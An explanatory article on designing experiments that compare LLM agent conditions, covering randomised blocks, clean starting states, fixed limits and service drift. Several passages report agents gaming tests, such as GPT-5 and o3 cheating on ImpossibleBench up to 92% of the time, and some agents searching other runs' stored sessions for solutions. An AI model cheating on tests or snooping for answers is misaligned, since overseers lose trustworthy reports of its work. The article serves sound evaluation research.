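# Randomised blocks, fresh contexts and fixed limits in experiments on LLM agents

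## What is measured when two agent conditions are compared?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that takes text as input and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works through repeated calls and tool use, such as opening files, running commands or searching the web, until it finishes a job or something stops it. People who build and study agents often change one part, such as the instructions, the tools or the stored notes about a user, and want to know whether that change caused a difference in what the agent does. Randomised blocks, fresh contexts and fixed limits make up an experimental design for answering this question. The experimenter runs the versions being compared close together in time and in random order, starts every run from the same clean state, and keeps constant the reasoning settings and the limits on tokens, the word fragments in which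 models read and write.

### How a run proceeds

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an LLM agent as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and enforces its limits. Anyone who evaluates an agent therefore evaluates the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Two research groups can use the same model and still test different agents if their harnesses differ.

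In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness first assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. The opening context holds general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes any requested call, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

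A limit can also end the cycle. Many harnesses stop a run after a certain number of turns, minutes or dollars. Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together. A limit that stops or cuts a run is a ceiling. When a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and continues. Until the harness shortens the context, the result of an early tool call remains in the input to every later step, so one odd file listing or mistaken edit can affect everything that follows.

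### Tasks, conditions and outcomes

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent repairs bugs in 40 code repositories. Under condition A, it receives its usual instructions. Under condition B, it receives the same instructions plus one sentence forbidding edits to test files, which contain code that checks whether a program works correctly. The experimenter wants to know whether the added sentence changes how often the agent edits those files.

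Each task is a repository with its bug and starting files, and it is identical under both conditions. A condition is one of the agent configurations or situations being compared; many papers call it an arm. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task under one condition, from start to stop, and repetitions are several runs of the same task under the same condition. With 40 tasks, two conditions and five repetitions, the experiment has 400 runs. These runs form 200 blocks. Here, a block is one run under A and one under B, on the same task and close together in time.

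Only the sentence may differ between A and B. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, builds this rule into software for auditing agents. The researcher writes one complete baseline configuration, and each condition overrides a stated part of it. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which compares tool interfaces, gives a long list of what its paired runs have in common, including the starting state, the version of the software behind the tools, the schedule of injected faults and the model identifier.

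The outcome is whatever the experimenter records for each run, and it needs a more precise definition than everyday language provides. For example, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined agents' repairs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, and found that 81.5% of them edit a test file. Much of this editing is useful, since the tests that agents added caught 68.1% of artificially injected bugs, while the existing regression tests in the same files caught 45.6%. An experimenter who counted every test edit as an attempt to cheat would badly misread these results.

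In the invented experiment, a run therefore scores 1 if any test file that existed at the start has changed or disappeared by the time the run stops, and 0 otherwise. A run that only adds a new test file scores 0, but one that adds a check to an old test file scores 1, since the added sentence forbids that too. The rule measures compliance with that sentence. Somebody worried about cheating would want a narrower rule, perhaps one that counts only deleted or weakened tests.

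A comparison of two agent conditions can measure behaviour, such as whether the agent edited the tests, or success, such as whether it fixed the bug. A change to the agent can affect one without affecting the other. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming problems whose tests contradict the written specification, so that an agent can pass only by some shortcut. Across four wordings of the instructions, GPT-5's rate of cheating ranged from 1% under the strictest wording to 92%, while performance on the original, solvable problems showed no statistically significant difference. A team that tracked only success would have missed the change in cheating. The models tested have since been superseded, but the distinction between behaviour and success does not depend on them.

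In the same work, all four wordings contained an order not to modify the tests, including those under which GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85% of the time. The wordings differed in the guidance around that order, so a bare prohibition can't be assumed to have much effect. Agents could also cheat without editing tests, for example by writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the answer it expects. If condition B lowers the rate of test edits in the invented experiment, agents in some runs may have switched to such methods, which the outcome as defined would miss.

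Some agent behaviour has no measure of success. Hagar asked whether a short stored note about a user changes which news sources an agent cites on the 2026 US midterm elections. No correct list of sources exists to score the answers against, so the experiment can measure only the difference between the sources the agent cites with the note and those it cites without it.

### The average difference over tasks

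An agent given the same task twice under the same condition may edit the tests once and leave them alone the next time, partly because the model draws its words at random. Each task therefore has a probability of the outcome under each condition. Write pA(t) for the probability that a run on task t ends with an edited test file under condition A, and pB(t) for the same probability under B. The quantity the experiment is after is

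D = (1/40) × Σ [pB(t) − pA(t)], summed over the 40 tasks.

If D is −0.25, the sentence lowers the chance of a test edit by 25 percentage points on the average task. The experimenter can't observe the probabilities directly and estimates each one by the share of runs that scored 1. For example, three edits in five runs under A and one in five under B give an estimate of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for that task. The mean of the 40 task estimates is the estimate of D. Within a block, the paired difference is the outcome under B minus the outcome under A, which here is always −1, 0 or 1. Since every task has five blocks, the mean of the 200 paired differences equals the mean of the task estimates.

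Hagar's analysis has this form, with one more layer. He ran six models on five questions under ten conditions, ten times each, for 3,000 runs in all. He matched each run that had a stored note to a run without one that used the same model, question and order of search results. He then averaged the differences over repetitions, then questions, then models. A note that the user likes a certain publisher raised the chance of that publisher appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points.

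An average effect can hide large differences between models or repositories. A second note, saying that the user distrusts mainstream media, raised citation of a misinformation article by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the six models. The rate rose from 24% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, while the three OpenAI models did not cite such an article under any condition. Similarly, in the invented experiment, a D of −0.25 could mean a moderate effect in every repository, or a large effect in ten repositories and none in the other thirty.

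Suppose the experimenter runs each condition once on a single task, and the true probabilities are 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, a difference of −0.4. One pair of runs can only give a difference of −1, 0 or +1. If the runs are independent, the result is −1 with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, +1 (the wrong direction) with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and 0 in the remaining 44% of cases. If the sentence had no effect and both probabilities were 0.6, the two runs would still disagree 48% of the time. Running one such pair on each of the 40 tasks gives a rough estimate of D.

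In the statistical framework of potential outcomes, each slot, or position in the running order of a block, has one outcome that would occur under A and another that would occur under B. The difficulty is that the experimenter sees only the outcome for the condition that ran. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), a randomised study in blocks of two slots, states that this framework requires that no run affect the outcome of another and that each condition have exactly one version, the same in every block. The study used 320 separate calls with no shared memory and byte-identical templates, but it still classes both requirements as assumptions about its apparatus. This is correct, because data from the runs alone would not establish either of them.

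### Giving the same task again

Human subjects remember a task, so repeating it under every condition would be awkward. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers reproduced results from 20 published papers, sometimes with an agent's help and sometimes without. Each researcher worked on a given paper under only one condition, and took the papers in a randomised order to reduce the effects of learning. When people do go through every condition, the experimenter has to remove the effects of the previous one. *Haptically Experienced Animacy Facilitates Emotion Regulation* (2026) showed participants a minute of rippling-water video before each 75-second condition, gave them a five-minute break between blocks, and varied the order of conditions from person to person.

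Most of this does not apply to an LLM. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the model as a function f(p) → a from a prompt p to an answer a, so that nothing outside the prompt influences the answer. Commercial services mostly work the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes Claude's programming interface as stateless, so the harness must send the full conversation with every request (a feature in beta testing, message threads, lets the service keep the conversation instead). An agent can therefore attempt the same repair ten times, five under A and five under B, without any attempt affecting a later one, provided the harness starts each with a fresh context, one that contains nothing left by an earlier run.

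### Four rival explanations

Suppose test edits are less common under B after all 400 runs. The added sentence may be the reason, but there are four other possible explanations.

Chance can produce a gap between two conditions even over many tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, with no change to the agent. Variation of this size can easily hide the effect of a small intervention. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), which switches written lessons in an agent's memory on and off at random, measures the lessons in groups because the effect of a single lesson can rarely be distinguished from noise in a few hundred runs.

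Drift is change over time in the model service, the machines or the outside world that is not part of any condition. If all the A runs happen on Monday and all the B runs on Thursday, anything that changed in between is counted as an effect of the difference between the conditions. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two harness configurations at three context window sizes and found a smaller gap between them at larger windows. But the three rounds of runs took place one after another, and the paper acknowledges that its data cannot separate the effect of window size from the effect of when each round ran.

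Carry-over is an effect of one run on a later run. It can occur even when the model's weights are fixed, because agents leave files behind and can find them. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a review of about 43,000 runs, in 72 of which an agent had searched a database of stored sessions. Other agents looked for solution files from other runs. File permissions blocked them, but all the agents shared one temporary folder. The main trends held without the 11% of runs that might have had such access, and again when agents were rerun in sealed environments, so the leak did little harm there. It would do more harm in an experiment where a B run could find tests edited in an A run.

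Limits and settings that are nominally the same for both conditions can also affect them unequally. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, varied reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. Higher effort helped five of ten models and left four unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0%, and it hit the 20-step cap in 91.9% of its failed attempts, so the drop reflects the cap at least as much as the reasoning. In the invented experiment, the extra sentence might lead the agent to inspect more files before changing anything. A tight limit on turns would then cut off more B runs before they reached a test file, and the rate of edits would fall even though the agent had not become more obedient.

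Repeating each condition over many runs makes chance differences smaller, and random assignment provides a basis for judging how large they could be. Running conditions A and B close together, in an order drawn at random for each block, keeps drift over time from consistently favouring either condition. Starting every run from a clean state removes carry-over between runs. Using the same settings for both conditions, with limits high enough that runs seldom reach them, keeps the limits from affecting one condition more than the other. *RINI* (2026), a study of proposals that models write from different source literature, combines all of these measures. It ran 180 blocks of three conditions, with the order randomised within each block, and used separate calls so that no condition's output entered another's context. The tools, instructions and output limits were the same throughout each block.

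## What else can change while an experiment is running?

The 400 runs of the invented experiment might take an afternoon on a large cluster or two weeks on a small budget. In that time the developer may replace the model or misconfigure a server, and the maker of the harness may change a default setting. Other customers may slow the service down, the experimenter's own machines may get busier, and new versions of packages and websites may appear. Developers have documented several serving faults with exact dates, but the claim that agents do better at some hours than at others rests on an anecdote.

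### A changed model under the same name

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered as dated snapshots. In one task, the models had to reason step by step to decide whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

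The study also asked the questions without the request to reason step by step, so it compared two conditions. The request raised the accuracy of the March version of GPT-4 from 59.6% to 84.0%, but that of the June version only from 51.0% to 51.1%. An experimenter who ran the plain prompt in March and the step-by-step prompt in June would have compared 59.6% with 51.1% and concluded that the request lowers accuracy, although it did not do so for either version.

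Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the paper showed only a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers inferred. In the paper's first version, all 500 test numbers were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. On a test of primes alone, that switch would look like a collapse in mathematical skill. The coding test had a similar flaw, since it checked only whether a reply ran unedited, and the June version had begun to add text around its programs.

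Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the accuracies above come from this mixed set. The March version did better than guessing on it, but the composites were easier because they included even numbers, while Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30. Both sides agree that behaviour changed between March and June, which is enough to spoil a comparison of test edits between runs from those months, whether or not ability changed. The size of such changes depends heavily on the task, however. According to Chen and colleagues, *ChatLog*, a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers to standard benchmarks over time, found mostly shifts below 5%.

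Services can also change without notice. To measure how often this happens, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint a minimal prompt, recorded the probabilities it returned for the next token, and tested whether the averages had shifted. The six providers with the most frequent changes had 36 likely changes in total over about 31 endpoint-years of tracking, slightly more than one per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has roughly a 2% chance of changing during a one-week experiment and a 9% chance during a month-long one.

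These figures are only a rough guide. The method can detect a single step of further training, so some of the changes it flags would not visibly affect an agent. It also works only with services that return probabilities, and most of these providers host open-weight models, so the rate may not hold for Claude or the newest GPT models.

Things other than the weights can also change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider puts before the user's text), compression of the model to save money, different graphics processors and routing errors. The chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt three times in 2025, because of rogue employees or a bad update.

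### Serving faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025, while the model names stayed the same. The first, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next token. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Haiku 3.5, rolled back the responsible code for that model on 4 September, and suspected that the bug affected two other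 models.

The misrouting was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. An agent makes many calls in one run, so a fault like this tends to affect whole runs rather than single answers spread across all runs. If all the A runs had taken place on 28 August and all the B runs on 31 August, B would probably have had more affected runs. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the effect on the results, because the company gives the share of requests affected but not how much worse the answers were. Its own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

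OpenAI found much less when it investigated similar complaints that Codex was getting worse around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the Codex team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. A sampling bug that could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team concluded that two months of prompt changes had not contributed to any decline. A change in the service could therefore explain a difference between two conditions, but many changes have no measurable effect.

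The risk is probably higher just after a model's release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested the same open models through several providers and found that the providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Some providers returned empty or truncated replies, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. Epoch AI also says that new releases often have bugs that disappear over time. A condition run in the second week after a release could therefore beat one run in the first week only because there were fewer bugs.

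### Changed defaults

A harness can change while the model and its programming interface stay the same. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Claude Code, its software agent, to three such changes. One lowered the default reasoning effort. Another contained a bug that discarded earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The third added a system prompt instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. None of them affected the programming interface. For someone using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings, the three changes overlapped as follows.

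| Period in 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Bug discarding earlier reasoning | Length limits in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | high | no | no |
| 4 to 25 March | medium | no | no |
| 26 March to 6 April | medium | yes | no |
| 7 to 9 April | high | yes | no |
| 10 to 15 April | high | no | no |
| 16 to 20 April | high | no | yes |

Two conditions run three weeks apart could easily have fallen into different rows. The sizes of the effects are less clear than the dates of the changes. Anthropic's internal tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort. The bug probably spared most automated experiments, since their runs seldom sit idle for an hour. The length limits passed several weeks of internal testing, but in a broader set of evaluations run later, they lowered performance by 3% on one. The vendor introduced these limits by adding a single sentence,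 which is also how condition B differs from A in the invented experiment. The vendor's sentence could have an effect as large as the one the experimenter is trying to measure.

### Traffic, latency and machine load

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) says that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. The post calls this observation anecdotal, and Anthropic has not quantified it. The observation is compatible with Anthropic's statement in its 2025 post-mortem that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A slower model of the same quality completes fewer steps before a time limit stops the run. If that is the whole mechanism, the time of day should matter much less in experiments that limit turns instead of minutes, but the post does not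 test this.

Outages have a more obvious effect. OpenAI describes an incident in which a configuration rollout slowed responses and caused its servers to reject Codex requests with a "too many requests" error. If a harness records a rejected request as a failed run, whichever condition is running at the time gets a lower score.

The effect of load on speed is easy to measure, unlike its effect on pass rates. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) tested the 31B Gemma 4 model on four graphics processors. It produced 38.1 tokens per second when it served one request and 18.2 per second for each of 16 simultaneous requests. One agent in that work had a time limit of eight minutes, which allows about 18,300 tokens at the first rate and about 8,700 at the second, before subtracting the time tools take. An experimenter who runs condition A one job at a time and condition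 B with 16 jobs in parallel has in effect given B less than half the token budget. Memory and processor limits can also matter. In Anthropic's tests, scores on one benchmark were 6 percentage points higher under the most generous allowance than under the strictest.

### Packages and websites

A package that an agent depends on can change what the model reads even when the agent's own files stay the same. Nguyen found that google-adk, a framework for building agents, labels tool results in the prompt based partly on whether the model's name contains a certain string, and that this rule differs between releases. An upgrade halfway through an experiment could therefore alter every later prompt without causing any run to fail.

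The consequences may be small. Nguyen tested four differences of this general kind in 4,620 runs with a smaller Gemma model and detected no change in the share of tasks solved. The largest estimate was a drop of 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +0.4. An effect of a few points is still possible, and other behaviour may have changed, since the experiment measured only success.

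Changes to websites could plausibly affect an experiment's results, but there is little measurement of this effect. Epoch AI notes that agents with web access sometimes find the benchmark's own data, or sites that repost parts of its problems, and that evaluators must keep extending their lists of blocked domains. If somebody posts a solution between the A runs and the B runs, only the agents in the B runs can find it. An experiment like Hagar's, on news about an election, would be especially vulnerable to such changes if its agents searched the live web, because the available articles change every day.

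### Conditions from separate sessions

Nguyen's early experiments with the 31B model compared two agent designs in separate sessions under different load. The agents had to fix reported issues in Python repositories. In the design called W1, a lead agent hands the task to a second agent, which writes the code. W3 uses the same coding agent, but its lead agent cannot submit a solution and can only pass the task on and restart the coder. On the same 30 tasks, W1 solved 20 and W3 solved 16. Nguyen concludes that the data are not enough to tell whether the changed lead agent or the session accounts for the gap.

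Chance could also explain the difference. Only W1 solved five of the six tasks on which the designs disagreed, and only W3 solved the other. If each design were equally likely to win such a task, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Another of Nguyen's agents, with identical files, solved three of ten tasks in one session and six in another on different hardware. On 40 further tasks, again in separate sessions, W3 solved 22 and a revised version of W1 solved 19, bringing the totals to 38 of 70 for W3 and 39 for W1. AI agents ran these experiments and wrote them up, but the result of every run is public, so others can check the counts. Mixing W1 and W3 in a single queue would have ruled out the session as an explanation, but not chance.

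In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Junjie Chen (2026) used conditions from different batches and limited the conclusions for that reason. The study used a benchmark in which an agent serves retail customers and reads three kinds of English text: a policy, tool descriptions and error messages. Chen translated the text into Chinese one kind at a time and counted how often a run collapsed, meaning that the agent gave at least five nearly empty replies in a row without using a tool.

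The three conditions in which only one part was translated, 3,240 runs in all, ran in the same batch. Collapse rates were 0.65% with translated tool descriptions, 2.59% with a translated policy and 4.54% with translated error messages. The two comparison conditions came from batches run at least a day earlier. In those, 9.81% of runs collapsed with everything in English and 1.76% with everything in Chinese. The provider offered no fixed model version, so the service could have changed between batches. Chen matched runs by task and other settings, but points out that matching cannot remove drift that affects a whole period.

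The study therefore claims that each translation is associated with fewer collapses, and treats the order of the three as an observation that needs confirmation. This seems about right. Drift would have to be large to produce a fall from 9.81% to 0.65%. The gap of 1.11 percentage points between translating only the tool descriptions and translating everything could much more easily be due to drift or chance, because the two conditions ran in different batches and the design had only a 17% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The differences among the three single translations are less exposed to drift because those runs shared a batch.

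Even that batch was interrupted for just under an hour when the platform rebuilt the environment in which the runs took place. Chen checked for drift over intervals about ten times as long and found no sign of a new model version, but does not claim to have ruled one out. A negative result from one probe is weak reassurance, since Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the faults of August 2025. Repeating the conditions in reversed order within the same period would be a better test, as Chen notes, but the study did not do this.

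## How are runs arranged in randomised blocks?

### Fisher's field experiments

If an agronomist puts fertiliser A on the northern half of a field and fertiliser B on the southern half, B will look better if the southern soil is better. An experimenter who runs agent condition A on Monday and B on Thursday has the same problem. Ronald Fisher worked on this problem at the Rothamsted Experimental Station, an agricultural institute in England. The station's director had invited him there in 1919, when he was a young mathematician, according to Speed's *Introduction to Fisher (1926) The Arrangement of Field Experiments* (1992). Fisher's essay *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) was his first attempt to set out principles for laying out such trials, nine years before his book on the design of experiments.

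In a later note on the essay, Fisher wrote that the experimenters around him had somewhat confused two aims, greater precision and a valid estimate of error. A precise experiment gives a result close to the truth, while a valid estimate of error lets the experimenter judge how far off the result could be. A regular layout may well be precise, but it doesn't provide a valid estimate of error, because nobody knows whether the soil varies in a pattern that matches the layout.

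To compare two fertilisers in randomised blocks, the experimenter divides the field into blocks of neighbouring plots, gives each fertiliser one plot in every block, and draws lots to decide which plot gets which. Comparing plots within a block removes the differences between parts of the field that the experimenter knows about or suspects. The soil also varies within a block in ways that nobody knows. Drawing lots makes this variation equally likely to favour either fertiliser, and the experimenter can use the known probabilities of the draw to calculate the error.

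A trend across the field does not bias a randomised experiment, even one without blocks, but blocking makes the experiment more sensitive to the effects of the treatments (Webster and Lark, 2018). In an agent experiment, the blocks are stretches of time instead of strips of land. A block in the invented experiment also holds the repository constant, so it removes differences between easy and hard bugs as well as differences between Monday and Thursday.

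### Interleaved trials in performance testing

People who measure the speed of software on rented cloud machines have a problem much like that of agent experimenters, because other customers' programs slow the machines down unpredictably. Abedi and Brecht (2017), in *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, tested several running orders on data from other researchers, who had run the same benchmarks on Amazon's cloud every hour for a month in 2010. They labelled the measurements as if they came from two systems, A and B. Both labels stood for the same benchmark, so any difference between them had to be false.

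They began with the usual practice of taking 20 measurements of A and then 20 of B. They counted a false difference whenever the 95% confidence intervals of the two means did not overlap. False differences occurred in 12 of the 14 recorded series, at rates of 4.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, and in the worst case a system appeared to be 37.8% faster than itself. If the measurements had varied independently around a constant mean, only about 0.6% of the pairs would have failed to overlap. The intervals were too narrow because they reflected only the variation within each batch of 20, not the change between batches.

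Alternating the labels (A, B, A, B and so on) removed the false differences in two of the three series that Abedi and Brecht plotted. In the other series, every second measurement tended to be lower during part of the month, so alternation gave most of the low values to one label and produced three false differences. These disappeared when Abedi and Brecht drew a new random order for each round of A and B. They call this method randomised multiple interleaved trials, and note that it is essentially a randomised block design in which the blocks are intervals of time.

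The replay is good evidence against finishing all the runs of one condition before starting the other. It is weaker evidence that random order is better than alternation, since alternation failed in one stretch of one plotted series, and randomisation had not been necessary in the same researchers' earlier work on wireless networks. But the experimenter can't know in advance whether a regular disturbance will occur, and randomising the order takes almost no extra effort. Interleaving was nonetheless rare. Of the 38 papers at a 2016 cloud computing conference, nine reported experiments on public clouds, and all nine had measured each system either once or in consecutive trials.

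### The schedule, step by step

For an agent experiment, the procedure is as follows.

1. List every combination of task, model and repetition. The invented experiment has 40 repositories, one model and five repetitions, so the list has 200 entries.
2. Make one block from each entry, with as many slots as there are conditions. Here each block has two slots.
3. Shuffle the conditions over the slots, separately for each block. With two conditions, this amounts to tossing a fair coin.
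4. Shuffle the blocks. Without this step, all five repetitions on a repository would run one after another, and a fault lasting an hour might affect one repository badly and leave the others alone.
5. Save the seed, which is the number from which the program generates its random draws, together with the finished schedule, before the first run starts.
6. Execute the runs in the scheduled order and record when each one starts and stops.
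7. Replace or drop whole blocks according to a rule written down beforehand.

The first three blocks of the invented experiment might look like this.

| Run | Block | Repository | Repetition | Slot | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 1 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 5 | 3 | 31 | 5 | 1 | B |
| 6 | 3 | 31 | 5 | 2 | A |

Every repository is used both with and without the sentence forbidding test edits, and the draw decides only which slot gets which condition. Run 1 is a B run only because the coin for block 1 came up that way, and A was equally likely. If the sentence has no effect, the agent in run 1 would have done the same thing under either condition. The tests that experimenters apply to blocked data are based on this.

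Two of the three blocks start with B, and over 200 blocks the split will rarely be exactly even. Redrawing the schedule until the order looks right changes the probabilities on which those tests rely, so an experimenter who wants exact balance should build it into the procedure that generates the schedule. Saving the seed lets others regenerate the schedule and check that the runs followed it.

The rule for failed runs needs more thought than the shuffling. In the invented experiment, if the model service rejects a request or a machine crashes during either run of a block, the experimenter could discard both runs and add a new block for the same repository at the end of the schedule, with a freshly drawn order. Repeating only the broken run would pair the repeat with a run from hours or days earlier. The rule should not cover runs in which the agent gives up or reaches a limit, because the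 condition may have caused that. The experimenter should decide whether a run was broken before checking whether the agent edited a test file.

Even a good rule can introduce bias. If the added sentence makes runs longer, outages will interrupt more B runs than A runs, and the discarded blocks will tend to be those in which B ran longest. The experimenter should therefore report how many failures occurred under each condition. A large imbalance would suggest that the failures depend on the condition.

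### Drift arithmetic

Suppose the added sentence has no effect, but the rate of test edits rises evenly from 20% to 30% over the 400 runs because something in the service is changing. The probability of an edit in run i is then

p(i) = 0.20 + 0.10 × (i − 0.5)/400.

If the experimenter does all 200 A runs first, the A runs have an average rate of 22.5% and the 200 B runs that follow average 27.5%, so the sentence appears to increase test edits by 5 percentage points. If the rate rose by the same amount over a longer experiment, the false effect would stay at 5 points. More repetitions would only narrow the interval around it, making the experimenter more confident in a wrong answer.

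In a schedule of adjacent pairs, the rates in the two slots of a block differ by 0.10/400, or 0.025 percentage points. If B always took the later slot, the false effect would be 0.025 points instead of 5. If a coin flip decides the order, the false effect in each block is equally likely to be −0.025 or +0.025 points, so it averages zero.

Blocks remove drift in the general level of the outcome, but the effect of the condition can also drift. In 2023, for example, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved one version's performance considerably and the next version's hardly at all. If the service switched versions halfway through the invented experiment, a blocked schedule would give an unbiased average of the sentence's effect on the two versions, but that average might describe neither version well. The experimenter would need the recorded times to compare the early blocks with the late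 ones.

### Other ways of ordering the runs

The table compares five ways of ordering the runs in the same experiment. Each example shows the first eight runs, with spaces between any blocks.

| Order | Example | Slow drift | Regular disturbance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition after the other | AAAAAAAA | Becomes a false effect | Mostly averages out | None, since the setup changes only once |
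| Complete shuffling | BBABAAAB | No bias, some added noise | No bias | Chance clusters of one condition |
| Round-robin | AB AB AB AB | Almost entirely removed | Can become a false effect | No random draw on which to base a test |
| Randomised blocks | AB AB BA AB | Almost entirely removed, no bias | No bias | Frequent switching between conditions |
| Balanced by position | BA AB AB BA | Almost entirely removed, no bias | No bias | Restrictions on the number of blocks and on the analysis |

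Complete shuffling puts all 400 runs into one random order. *Boosting Metrics for Cloud Services Evaluation* (2017) describes an experiment of this kind, with 210 benchmark trials on each cloud machine. The experimenters gave every trial random numbers in a spreadsheet and left out blocking to keep the demonstration simple. Hagar's software for auditing agents can also execute runs in a random order from a saved seed.

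For slow drift, complete shuffling is nearly as good as blocking. With the rise from 20% to 30%, a shuffled order would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. That is too small to notice in an experiment of this size, where the agent's randomness contributes around 4 points.

Short, severe faults are a better argument for blocks. If a fault raises the edit rate by 40 points during 40 consecutive runs, a shuffled order has about a 13% chance of splitting those runs 25 to 15 or more unevenly between the conditions. A 25 to 15 split would create a false difference of 2 points in the final result. In a blocked schedule, the 40 runs contain 20 of each condition, or at worst 21 and 19 if the fault begins and ends in the middle of a block. Blocks also help when the money runs out early. After 150 complete blocks, the experimenter has 150 runs under each condition on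 the same tasks, while a shuffled experiment that stops after 300 runs leaves uneven sets of runs for the two conditions.

A round-robin schedule needs no random numbers and spreads the conditions evenly over time. Its weakness, which Abedi and Brecht found, is that a disturbance repeating at the same interval as the schedule can affect some conditions more than others. If each run takes about half an hour and the experimenter's machine backs up every hour, the backup could coincide with every A run and no B run.

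Balancing by position means that each condition occupies each slot equally often. In the invented experiment, 100 blocks would run A first and 100 would run B first, with a random draw deciding which blocks run A first. This cancels any constant difference between the slots, such as one caused by a machine that is always slower to start. The gain over tossing a coin for each block is small when there are many blocks. With 200 tosses, the number of blocks that start with A typically differs from 100 by about seven. If the second slot raised the edit rate by 5 points, a split of 107 to 93 would produce a false effect of 0.35 points. With only ten blocks, the imbalance could matter much more.

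For more than two conditions, the classic balanced layout is the Latin square, which the manual *Principles and Practice of Field Experimentation* (1935) covers immediately after randomised blocks. With four conditions, blocks in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put every condition in every position once, so keeping this balance requires a multiple of four blocks. This square has a defect, because any run that follows A within a block is B, so anything A leaves behind would affect only B. Other squares vary the neighbours, but a clean reset between runs deals with the problem more directly. Balance also restricts the random draw of orders, and the analysis must account for this.

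With five repetitions per repository, the invented experiment can balance positions across all 40 repositories but not within each one. Plain coin tosses are good enough for it. An experimenter with four conditions and a dozen blocks would have more reason to use a Latin square.

### Parallel runs and fast drift

Few people will run 400 agent jobs strictly one at a time. The simplest way to run them in parallel is to put the blocked schedule into a single queue and let several workers take the next job whenever they are free. Nguyen's experiments with a small Gemma model worked in a similar way, with eight jobs at a time on one workstation. All the conditions of an experiment shared one queue, so they also shared the load and the time of day. (Nguyen uses "block" for a whole session on one machine, which may contain thousands of runs.)

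Parallel runs can affect one another. An A run that uses a lot of memory may slow down a B run on the same machine, and a condition that uses many tokens may exhaust an account's rate limit for every job in progress. Mixing the conditions keeps these effects from falling on only one condition, but the runs are not fully independent.

Another option is to start all the runs of a block at the same time on separate machines. The experimenter must then assign the runs at random to machines instead of to positions in time. If A always ran on one machine and B on the other, a difference between the machines would look like an effect of the sentence. Abedi and Brecht suggest reassigning the systems to machines at random for every trial, but they left a full design and evaluation to future work.

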